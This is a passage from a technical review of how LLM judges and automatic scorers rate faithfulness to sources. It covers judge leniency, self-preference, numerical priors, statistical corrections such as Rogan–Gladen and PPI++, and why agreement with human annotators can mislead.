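The average is 0.95 in every row. One-claim answers all score 0 or 1, and nearly all three-claim answers score 1 or 0.67. FACTS Grounding's all-or-nothing rule gives every answer a 0 or 1, regardless of length.

Some tools have the opposite problem and almost never give full marks. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored twenty responses with RAGAS, which reports the share of a response's statements that the context supports. All twenty scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean. RAGAS counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

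### Leniency

*Judging the Judges* (2024) models leniency as a default. The judge applies the criteria correctly with probability c, and otherwise passes the claim with probability d whether or not it is supported. So it passes a supported claim with probability c + (1 − c)d and an unsupported one with probability (1 − c)d. If c is 0.21 and d is 0.95, the judge passes 96% of supported claims and 75% of unsupported ones. Someone who tested it only on supported claims would think it excellent. Judges probably fall back on this default more often with long sources, which contain more passages that look like support.

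*Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses the term "agreeableness bias" for a high pass rate for good items combined with a low rejection rate for bad ones, and found that ordinary voting does not remove it. If three judges with the rates above err independently, a majority vote passes 84% of unsupported claims, up from 75% for one judge, because each judge is wrong about such claims more often than it is right. Letting any single judge veto a claim lowers the figure to 42%, but then only 88% of supported claims pass. *Beyond Consensus* also tried letting a minority of judges veto, but found that the judges' shared bias limited this rule too. It instead used human-labelled examples to fit a regression that corrects for the bias.

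*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) measured leniency in five recent judges. Expert native speakers graded 302 responses to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, with an average score of 36.2%, and the judges applied the same grading criteria. In the table, a positive mean error means the judge scored higher than the experts did.

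| Judge | Mean error, points | Mean size of error, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 |

Four of the five were lenient on average. Grok 4.3 had the largest errors, but they mostly cancelled out, which is why both columns matter.

The design makes leniency easier to find than strictness. The experts wrote penalty criteria only for errors they had seen in that response, and the judges received those criteria. A judge that disagreed with an expert about a penalty could therefore only be more lenient, and it could be stricter only by withholding credit for correct content. But the judges missed errors that the criteria had described to them, whereas a judge of faithfulness usually has to find the errors unaided. The questions tested cultural and linguistic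 knowledge, so the size of the judges' scoring errors may not carry over to faithfulness.

Mohammadi's experiment is closer to the subject, although its sources were short. Each of its 30 cases paired a three-part question with reference material covering one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times, with and without an instruction to use only the material. Two judges then looked for parts where a model had answered correctly from the material but added an unsupported claim. The table gives the share of covered parts where each judge found this error.

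| Answers from | Told to use only the material | Haiku 4.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 26% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 8% | 19% |

The answers are the same in both columns, so the whole difference comes from the judge. With the instruction, most of the remaining errors were claims that a model had made stronger than the source. For example, according to the source, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with a flat "no". Leniency matters most for this kind of error, because the source covers the point and only the dropped qualification makes the claim unsupported.

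Mohammadi takes the gap as a sign that Haiku is lenient. That is probably right, but the hand checks don't show that all of Sonnet's extra findings were real errors. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Mohammadi then reread the disagreements and found three strengthened claims that Haiku had missed and three close paraphrases wrongly flagged in the hand labels.

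Changing the judge also changed the comparison between the two answering models. Without the instruction, Haiku 4.5 handled 54% of parts correctly and Llama 44% when Haiku was the judge. With Sonnet as the judge, the figures were 30% and 32%, too close to tell apart.

### Judges grading their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge model's leniency towards its own output. Familiarity may explain part of it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite evidence that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and a model's own output is likely to be predictable to it.

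A judge that gives its own answers high scores may simply have written better answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for this with three human grades for each of 5,364 responses. Their regression predicts a judge's score from the human score, how generously the judge scores overall, which quality is being graded, and whether the response came from the judge or a model in the same family. If people rate two responses equally and the judge gives its own 0.02 more, the extra 0.02 is counted as self-preference.

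GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses on all six qualities. On faithfulness, Mistral Large favoured its own responses more than it did on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B graded its own responses lower than their human scores warranted. The effects were small, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could reverse their order.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, found no statistically significant self-preference in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B or Mistral Large 3. But they had only 40 outputs per measure from each judge's own model, which is probably too few to detect an effect of 0.02. In Mohammadi's experiment, changing the judge from Haiku to Sonnet raised the rate of added claims by 31 points for Haiku's answers and by 15 for Llama's. Self-preference could produce that pattern,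 but so could a difference in how Haiku and Llama write.

### Favourite numbers

A judge might also give many 4s because it tends to produce the number 4. Some numbers are much more common than others in the text language models learn from, and this could affect the grades a judge gives.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou et al., 2025) compared five judges with human graders on the general quality of about 4,800 responses. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of them. Mistral Small gave 4 more often than people did, and GPT-4o also favoured 4. The same response could therefore get a different grade from a different judge.

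The researchers then listed the grade descriptions in a different order, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals, without changing what the grades meant. GPT-4o changed between 16% and 28% of its grades, depending on the change and the dataset, and the small Qwen3-8B changed between 28% and 46%. But the distribution of grades stayed much the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B. If GPT-4o gave so many 4s because of the digit itself, replacing digits with letters should have changed the distribution. Its stability suggests that much of the tendency is toward a fairly good grade, whatever the symbol, which is closer to leniency than to number preference.

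Examples had a stronger effect. When the prompt included a sample answer graded from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give similar grades to everything else. A sample answer graded 5 did not distort the distribution this way, and it produced some of the best agreement with human graders.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran a more direct test by reversing the scale. In the normal prompt, 5 means excellent, and in the reversed prompt, 1 does. The researchers subtracted each reversed grade from 6, so a judge that followed the descriptions of the grades would get the same result with both prompts.

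Judges also give different grades when the prompt doesn't change, and Kim and colleagues allowed for this by running the normal prompt twice. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its grade 97.7% of the time and matched it after reversal 80.8% of the time, a drop of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 matched its grade about as often after reversal, 81.9% of the time, but repeated it only 86.2% of the time when the prompt stayed the same, so reversal lowered its agreement by about 4 points. On a ten-point scale, some judges repeated their grade only about 64% of the time. Li and colleagues did not allow for this, so some of the changes they counted were probably ordinary inconsistency.

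Reversal caused extra disagreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. In 25 of them, the loss was over two points and its 95% interval excluded zero. For six of the seven judges, the loss on the news summaries was smallest when they graded consistency with the source, perhaps because the source gives the judge something definite to check. The seventh, GPT-5.4, had its largest loss, 8.7 points, on consistency.

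These results show that the direction of the scale matters, but not which numbers a judge favors. A judge would produce the same disagreement if it sometimes failed to apply the reversed scale, where 1 means excellent.

Averaging the normal grades with those converted from the reversed scale can cancel a judge's bias towards high numbers. Suppose a summary deserves a 4, but the judge always writes one number too high. It gives 5 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale it gives 3 instead of 2, which converts to 3, so the average is 4. In practice the two errors may not be equal. Averaging improved agreement with human grades in 13 of 14 tests, but never by more than 0.04 on a rank correlation, and it requires running the judge twice.

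### Near-certain verdicts

Classifier scores reach the ends of the scale for a different reason: how developers train the classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, then converts the raw scores to probabilities. With two labels, the probability of the favoured label depends only on the gap z between the raw scores and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A gap of 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.98 and 8 gives 0.9997.

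Training reduces a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. When the favoured label is correct, the penalty is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8, and it never reaches zero. Once the classifier gets most training examples right, training can therefore keep lowering the penalty by widening every gap, even if no verdict changes. The labels also make the probabilities more extreme. If three of five annotators choose "entailment", the label is normally just "entailment", so training moves the probability towards 1 instead of 0.6.

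A score of 0.98 therefore doesn't mean that the classifier is right 98% of the time. Developers can bring the scores closer to real error rates by dividing every gap by a constant fitted on labelled examples. If the constant is 4, a gap of 8 becomes a gap of 2 and the score falls from 0.9997 to 0.88. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but with two labels it doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same.

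An LLM judge that writes a grade from 1 to 5 also discards information, since five values cannot separate hundreds of answers. G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, recovers some of it. A language model chooses each token from a list of probabilities, and G-Eval multiplies every possible grade by the probability of its token and adds up the results:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5).

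Suppose the judge gives one answer a 5 with probability 0.60, a 4 with probability 0.35 and a 3 with probability 0.05. The weighted score is 3.00 + 1.40 + 0.15 = 4.55. If it gives another answer a 5 with probability 0.90 and a 4 with probability 0.10, the weighted score is 4.90. Both answers would get a 5 if only the most likely rating counted, but the weighted score ranks the second higher.

The method fails when nearly all the probability falls on one grade. A judge that writes out its reasoning first may state its conclusion before it reaches the grade. The token for 5 might then get a probability of 0.999 for both answers, and the scores bunch again. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, but a developer can estimate them by asking for the grade many times, which costs more.

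Weighting grades by their probabilities doesn't remove leniency either. If a judge misses an invented claim and gives 5 a probability of 0.95, the bad answer still gets a high score. A preference for certain numbers also remains in the probabilities. Kim and colleagues cite a method by Asato and colleagues (2026) that estimates this preference by prompting the model for random numbers, then adjusts the grade probabilities. Averaging can also hide signs of a possible serious error. A judge that gives 1 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each scores the answer 3, the same as one that gives 3 a probability of 1.

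Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, tested a simpler confidence score. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes or no, and they used the probability of its answer to convert it into a score between 0 and 1, so a more confident yes scored higher. They compared this with a five-point grade from the same model. The table gives each method's correlation with human grades.

| Task | Five-point grade | Yes or no with probability |
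|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.729 |
| Long answers | 0.658 | 0.659 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.232 | 0.427 |
| Dialogue summaries, scored point by point | 0.465 | 0.578 |

The confidence score did better on two tasks, worse on one and the same on another. People judged the question-answering responses mainly against a reference answer, so those rows are weak evidence of how well either method measures faithfulness to a source. The last row is more relevant, and there the confidence score did better. Malin and colleagues also found that the judge tended to overestimate faithfulness, which neither method would correct.

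### Strict judges, and judges that avoid the ends

Some judges are strict. Dalerci and colleagues had three judges score the faithfulness of the same 200 outputs. Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest of the three scores for 90% of the outputs. It marked an answer as unfaithful unless the context stated a causal link outright, even when the answer matched the reference answer exactly, but Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that a reader could infer. A judge as strict as GPT-4o mini would reject many true claims that combine several passages.

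The judges also ranked the outputs differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.55 between pairs of judges. A fixed adjustment to their scores therefore wouldn't have made them agree.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found that two judges of AI agents tended toward opposite errors. They edited transcripts so that the agent either broke the rules of its task or kept to them. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 15 of 16 good transcripts but caught only 11 of 16 violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 of 16 violations but accepted only 12 of 16 good transcripts. The exact rates are uncertain with so few transcripts, but the example shows why a developer should measure both kinds of error.

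Some judges avoid the ends of the scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, asked models from three companies to grade clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. The set had about 100 drawings at each score from 0 to 5. The models often gave a 1 to drawings that clinicians had scored 0, and a 4 to those they had scored 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty graded examples, five for each score, did not stop this.

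Some movement towards the middle is unavoidable, because errors can only raise the score of a drawing that deserves 0 and lower the score of one that deserves 5. But image models that the researchers had trained for the task produced scores much closer to the true distribution, so random error doesn't explain all of the movement. In faithfulness tests, where most answers deserve a high grade, the same tendency would make scores bunch just below the top and pull the average down. The study tested grading of pictures, not text, so it is mainly a reason not to assume that every judge inflates scores.

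### What leniency does to a comparison

Take the judge that passes 96% of supported claims and 75% of unsupported ones. The source supports 70% of system A's claims and 80% of system B's. The judge then passes

- 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 89.7% of A's claims, and
- 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 91.8% of B's.

Scores can range only from 75%, for a system that invented everything, to 96%, for a perfect one. Both systems therefore look good, and a ten-point difference between them shrinks to 2.1 points.

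The smaller gap is also much harder to detect. If claims are independent, the expected difference reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance at about 140 claims per system with a perfect judge, but only at about 1,460 with the lenient judge.

A judge that passes too many bad items can still score some systems too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overestimates systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates those above. At 75% the two kinds of error balance, since 0.30 × 0.25 equals 0.10 × 0.75. For the lenient judge here, the balance point is 94.9%. Each system's score is only 21% as far from that point as its true rate is, so scores bunch near 95% although the systems differ widely.

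### Recovering the true rate

If the judge's error rates are known, a developer can reverse the calculation. *Sensitivity* is the share of supported claims that the judge passes, here 0.96. *Specificity* is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, here 0.25. Write θ for the true share of supported claims. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two ways a claim can pass:

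observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For system A, this is (0.897 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.147 / 0.21 = 0.70, the true rate. For system B, it is 0.168 / 0.21 = 0.80. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978.

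The correction's denominator is twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1, so it shrinks to zero as the judge approaches guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge better than chance, and proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method as an alternative. No correction could fix the scores from the GPT-4o judge that did no better than guessing in the FACTS prompt tests.

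The formula can also return impossible values. If the lenient judge passed 97% of a sample, the corrected rate would be 105%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a judge reported no defects in a batch of an agent's conversations but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed defect rate is zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, so only the human review could show how many defects there were.

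### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In practice, a developer has to estimate the error rates from a *calibration set*, claims that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the judge scores n claims from a system, and the calibration set has m₁ supported and m₀ unsupported claims. Write p for the observed pass rate, a for sensitivity and b for specificity. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

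√( p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀ ) / (a + b − 1).

The first term under the root is the uncertainty in the raw score, and the other two are the uncertainty in the error rates. Dividing by a small denominator magnifies all three. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that intervals can widen sharply when the denominator is small.

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 of system A's claims, and the calibration set has 200 claims of each kind. The raw score is 89.7%, with a 95% interval of about 2 points either way. The corrected rate is 70%, with an interval of about 15 points either way. The correction removes the raw score's error on average, but leaves an interval too wide to separate A from B. A better judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, would narrow the interval to about 4 points either way with the same number of labels.

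*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes both sources of uncertainty in its interval. Its judge decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers redrew both the papers and the error rates at random 10,000 times, corrected the result each time, and took the middle 95% of the corrected values as the interval. The method still assumes the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs.

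That assumption is especially risky with long sources, since some judges become less accurate as the input grows. Suppose a developer measures the lenient judge on four-page documents, where it rejects 60% of unsupported claims, and then uses it on novels, where it rejects only 25%. If sensitivity stays at 0.96, the correction turns system A's 89.7% into (0.897 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.56, or about 89%, which is still 19 points too high. Smaller errors also distort the result. If the true specificity is 0.25, an estimate of 0.20 gives 61%, and an estimate of 0.30 gives 76%. The calibration claims should therefore come from sources of the same length and kind as the real task, and include a similar share of claims that combine passages.

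Using the same judge error rates for different systems requires what *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance, meaning that the judge makes errors at the same rates whichever model wrote the answers. Self-preference breaks this assumption, and so does a model whose errors are mostly slight exaggerations, because a judge will miss more of those than of plain inventions.

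A developer can avoid the assumption by labelling claims from the system being tested. If people labelled a random sample of 400 of system A's claims, those labels alone would estimate the true rate to within about 4.5 points, compared with 15 points for the corrected judge, which also used 400 labels. With a judge this lenient, correcting its scores makes sense only if the same labels can be reused for several systems.

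*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on the labelled claims + λ × (judge's rate on the new claims − judge's rate on the labelled claims).

Suppose people find 68% of the labelled claims supported, and the judge passes 89.0% of the labelled claims and 89.7% of the new ones. The estimate is then 68% plus λ times 0.7 points. λ is set to make the estimate as precise as possible, so it is small when the judge is weak. For system A, with 400 labelled and 1,000 new claims, λ would be about 0.34. The margin of error would shrink only from 4.5 points to 4.3, because the judge's verdicts add little information to the human labels.

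## What agreement with human annotators shows

The human labels that researchers use to test scorers can be wrong, and annotators often disagree with each other. High agreement with the labels can also be misleading. If annotators label 95% of answers faithful, a judge that calls every answer faithful will agree with them 95% of the time without detecting a single error.

### How people label answers to long sources

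*LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for human evaluation, surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of model-written ones. It recommends judging small units, such as clauses, instead of rating a whole summary. In one comparison, this cut the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8. Two people who notice errors in the same three clauses of a 20-clause summary might rate the whole at 60 and 90. If they judge each clause, both arrive at 85, and a disagreement over one clause changes the score by only 5 points. The smaller spread doesn't prove that the scores are right, because annotators who all overlook the same passage can agree on a wrong score.

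Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, had three annotators label 4,190 sentences from 408 summaries of scientific papers and government reports. At 250 words a minute, a 6,000-token source takes 18 minutes to read, so a different source for every summary would have meant about 120 hours of reading per annotator. To compare models fairly, the researchers used 12 models' summaries of each document, which cut the reading to 34 documents, or about 10 hours. The drawback is that labels which later studies reused cover only 34 sources. (The readers in FABLES cost about $1.65 a claim, and they had already read the books.)

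On average, 84% of the annotators agreed with the majority label. With three annotators and two labels, this figure can't fall below 67%, and 84% would mean that all three agreed on only about half the sentences. *Kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often annotators would agree if they assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If two people each flag 4 of 100 sentences and have one flagged sentence in common, they agree on 94 sentences. They would agree on about 92 by chance, so kappa is only 0.22. Kappa for Koh and colleagues' labels was 0.52.

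Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, list annotator agreement of 0.74 for the story summaries in the *LongEval* data and 0.53 for the biomedical ones. Two attorneys reached a kappa of only 0.17 on summaries of legislation, and two doctors reached 0.11 on medical summaries. Errors were fairly rare in the last two sets, which lowers kappa, but the experts evidently often flagged different sentences.

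Labelling mistakes also limit how good a scorer can appear. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are unfaithful, and annotators miss 10 of them and wrongly flag 19 faithful ones. A perfect judge would flag only 40 of the 59 sentences the annotators labelled unfaithful, and its measured balanced accuracy would be 0.83.

### When 95% agreement means nothing

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) reports that one judge agreed with a human expert on 90% of 300 answers, and another on 95% of 100 intermediate outputs. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.3% agreement on 100 responses. These judges checked answers against a reference or rated their quality, not their faithfulness, but the same problem affects any judge whose validation reports only percentage agreement.

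Suppose 95 of 100 answers are faithful, and compare four judges:

| Judge | Faithful answers passed (of 95) | Unfaithful answers flagged (of 5) | Agreement | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 95 | 0 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Misses most errors | 93 | 2 | 95% | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Catches every error | 90 | 5 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Catches every error, with more false alarms | 85 | 5 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.46 |

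The first three judges have the same agreement, although one of them is worthless. The fourth has lower agreement than the first but is far more useful. If half the answers were unfaithful, 95% agreement would always mean a balanced accuracy of 0.95. With an uneven split the two can differ, so the agreement figure can't be interpreted without knowing the mix of labels.

A paper should give the counts in all four cells of the table comparing the judge's labels with the human labels, or at least the number of faithful and unfaithful items and the judge's accuracy on each. It also needs enough unfaithful items to measure how often the judge catches them. If a judge catches 4 of 5, its measured rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 28% to 99%. Random sampling from a good system yields few errors, so researchers usually have to seek out or plant more. The paper should also report how well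 the annotators agreed with one another on the same items and whether they could see the judge's verdicts.

The expert in *FAIR-RAG* worked without seeing the judge's decisions. *ProMemAgent* had two annotators, who agreed with each other 93.9% of the time, about as often as its judge agreed with people. But neither paper's account of the validation gives the proportion of each label. Wan and colleagues' test of long-document scorers reports balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives the counts behind its judge's sensitivity and specificity.

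### People and GPT-4o on the same citations

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller comparison of human and LLM judgements. TREC is a series of public evaluations of search systems, and the US standards agency NIST supplied the annotators. The study covered 45 systems that answered 36 queries and could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence. Annotators and GPT-4o labelled each sentence as fully, partly or not supported by the first passage it cited, because the budget didn't cover the others. The passages were only 500 to 1,000 characters long, so the study tests how well a judge assesses support but not how well it finds evidence in a long source.

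For 22 of the queries, with 6,742 sentence–passage pairs, the annotators labeled the pairs from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. The label counts imply a kappa of about 0.33. The annotators found no support in 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. Of the pairs that the annotators labeled as having no support, GPT-4o gave about 40% the same label, 44% partial support and 17% full support.

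On the other 14 queries, annotators saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to about 0.57. The queries differed, but part of the rise probably came from annotators accepting labels they would not have chosen themselves. Showing annotators the judge's verdict during validation can therefore make the judge look better than it is.

Another person then relabelled 537 of the disagreements. Among those from the first group, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original annotator 31% of the time. This is better evidence that the original labels contained many mistakes than it is for Thakur and colleagues' conclusion that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. Annotators missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes apparently relied on what they already knew. But GPT-4o matched the new labels only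 half the time, and its own mistakes included overlooking the end of a sentence and treating security specialists as police. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, agreed with GPT-4o much more often than with the annotators, but that may only be because the two models make similar mistakes.

GPT-4o was better at ranking systems than at judging single citations. Kendall's tau between its ranking and the human one was above 0.79, so the two rankings ordered at most about one pair of systems in ten differently. GPT-4o's scores were still too high, averaging 0.64 compared with the annotators' 0.53 when full support counts as 1 and partial support as 0.5.

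### Eleven scorers on four datasets

Zhong and Litman tested how well automatic scorers match human labels on longer sources. They used these datasets:

| Dataset | Summaries | Average source length, by collection | Who wrote the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverSumm | 293 | 2,008 and 4,407 words | Older models (BART, PEGASUS) |
| LongEval | 80 | 3,888 and 7,457 words | Older models |
| Legal and medical | 200 | 1,681 and 1,797 words | Flan-T5-XL and GPT-3.5 |
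| UniSumEval | 980 | 978 to 6,296 words | Nine models, from BART to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 |

Three of the eleven scorers are entailment-based: AlignScore, the original MiniCheck, and InFusE, which adds source sentences to the premise one at a time. Zhong and Litman class four more as LLM-based: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, FineSurE (a prompt that also requires reasons and the type of error), and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck (a trained checker built on a language model). The last four are versions of StructScore, their own method, applied to the two MiniCheck models.

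Each summary has two kinds of human label. The *binary* label is 1 if every sentence is faithful and 0 otherwise. The *continuous* label is the share of sentences (or clauses) that are faithful. Only the continuous label distinguishes a summary with one error from one with fifteen. The first number in each cell is the AUC (out of 100) for the binary label, and the second is the correlation with the continuous label.

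| Scorer | DiverSumm | LongEval | Legal and medical | UniSumEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFusE | 87, 0.55 | 97, 0.72 | 74, 0.36 | 53, 0.05 |
| AlignScore | 85, 0.53 | 91, 0.74 | 76, 0.42 | 57, 0.21 |
| MiniCheck | 88, 0.57 | 87, 0.80 | 75, 0.48 | 57, 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 82, 0.59 | 84, 0.88 | 60, 0.44 | 70, 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83, 0.52 | 89, 0.90 | 57, 0.54 | 71, 0.54 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 62, 0.35 | 90, 0.94 | 67, 0.49 | 70, 0.41 |
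| FineSurE | 81, 0.49 | 85, 0.86 | 63, 0.32 | 69, 0.41 |
| MiniCheck, sentence adjustment | 89, 0.59 | 89, 0.81 | 77, 0.49 | 56, 0.08 |
| MiniCheck, full StructScore | 91, 0.63 | 90, 0.90 | 72, 0.43 | 55, 0.08 |
| MiniCheck 7B, sentence adjustment | 61, 0.34 | 90, 0.93 | 71, 0.51 | 65, 0.32 |
| MiniCheck 7B, full StructScore | 90, 0.62 | 86, 0.86 | 72, 0.47 | 59, 0.17 |

The choice between binary and continuous labels can change which scorer looks best. On LongEval, InFusE has the highest AUC, which uses binary labels, but the lowest correlation with continuous labels. Zhong and Litman attribute this to entailment-based scorers giving low scores to summaries whose faithfulness is near zero but not distinguishing degrees of unfaithfulness. The exact AUC values fit a split of 5 error-free summaries and 75 with errors, so InFusE's lead in AUC depends on how it scored only five summaries. Zhong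 and Litman recommend continuous labels for long summaries unless the labels are heavily skewed.

They also report balanced accuracy for the binary labels, which is between 50% and 58% for every scorer on UniSumEval, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Much of this poor result comes from the cut-off, because they average the sentence scores and use a threshold of 0.5. A perfect checker would give a ten-sentence summary with one error a score of 0.9 and pass it, although the summary's binary label is 0. On single sentences, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is 76%.

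The AUCs on DiverSumm are high partly because they pool summaries from different collections. MiniCheck scores 88 on the whole set but only 75 on its government reports and 77 on its scientific papers. Summaries of the reports are longer and so more likely to contain an error, which means a scorer can probably raise its pooled AUC by giving that whole group lower scores. Within single collections, the three entailment-based scorers range from 71 to 82 on DiverSumm and from 43 to 63 on UniSumEval, while GPT-4o and Gemini range from 68 to 79 on DiverSumm and from 61 to 78 on UniSumEval. The entailment-based scorers therefore do much worse on UniSumEval than on DiverSumm even without pooling.

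### Newer errors or a different dataset?

Newer models may make errors that are harder to detect, or UniSumEval may differ from the older sets in its documents and labels. Splitting UniSumEval by the model that wrote each summary helps separate these causes. The table gives correlations with the continuous labels.

| Scorer | DiverSumm, older models | UniSumEval, older models | UniSumEval, open LLMs | UniSumEval, proprietary LLMs |
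|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFusE | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| AlignScore | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| MiniCheck | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Both causes seem to matter. The entailment-based scorers do worse on UniSumEval even when older models wrote the summaries, while GPT-4o and Gemini do about as well there as on DiverSumm. One difference between the two datasets is how they label errors. About a quarter of the errors in DiverSumm are sentences too ungrammatical to make sense, a category UniSumEval doesn't have. More than half of UniSumEval's errors are information that isn't in the source. AlignScore caught 98% of these errors in DiverSumm but only 42% in UniSumEval.

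Within UniSumEval, almost every scorer gets worse as the summarising models get newer, which fits the idea of subtler errors. In one GPT-3.5 summary, a hunter of space pirates becomes a space pirate. But summaries by proprietary models are mostly faithful, so their human scores vary little, and that alone would lower the correlations. GPT-4o's lead also disappears on these summaries, which are the ones most like current answers. (The judges are old too, so newer ones may do better.)

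UniSumEval's sentence labels resemble the 95% example. Only 392 of the 5,299 sentences contain errors, so a judge that passed every sentence would agree with 93% of the labels. FineSurE flagged 1,129 sentences and caught about 73% of the errors. It agreed with only about 82% of the labels, but its balanced accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for a judge that passed every sentence. About three-quarters of its flags were false alarms according to the labels.

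However, some apparent false alarms may be correct. In DiverSumm, Zhong and Litman looked at the 200 sentences that the most scorers got wrong. The annotators had marked 177 of them as error-free, but many of those were incomplete or ungrammatical and had the wrong label.

### Surface features and padding

A scorer can agree with human labels by detecting something that usually accompanies faithfulness, such as shared words. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six scorers for this: SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck, the question-based QuestEval, and a prompt for GPT-4o-mini. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and as hard if it was confident and wrong.

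All six scorers did worse on the hard summaries, and QuestEval and SummaC dropped sharply. This suggests that they depend partly on the same surface features. Summaries that humans mislabeled could cause some of the drop, because they are likely to end up in the hard group even if the classifier was right about them.

The researchers' test with edited summaries doesn't have this problem. They took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal changes, and compared how the corrections and harmless edits affected the scores. Corrections barely changed QuestEval's scores. For SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, adding random source sentences to the uncorrected summary often raised the score as much as fixing the error did. MiniCheck and UniEval also gave lower scores to rewrites with negations. The rewrite in the printed example keeps the original meaning, so its lower score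 is a mistake, unlike many of the score drops in the stress test by Mujahid and colleagues.

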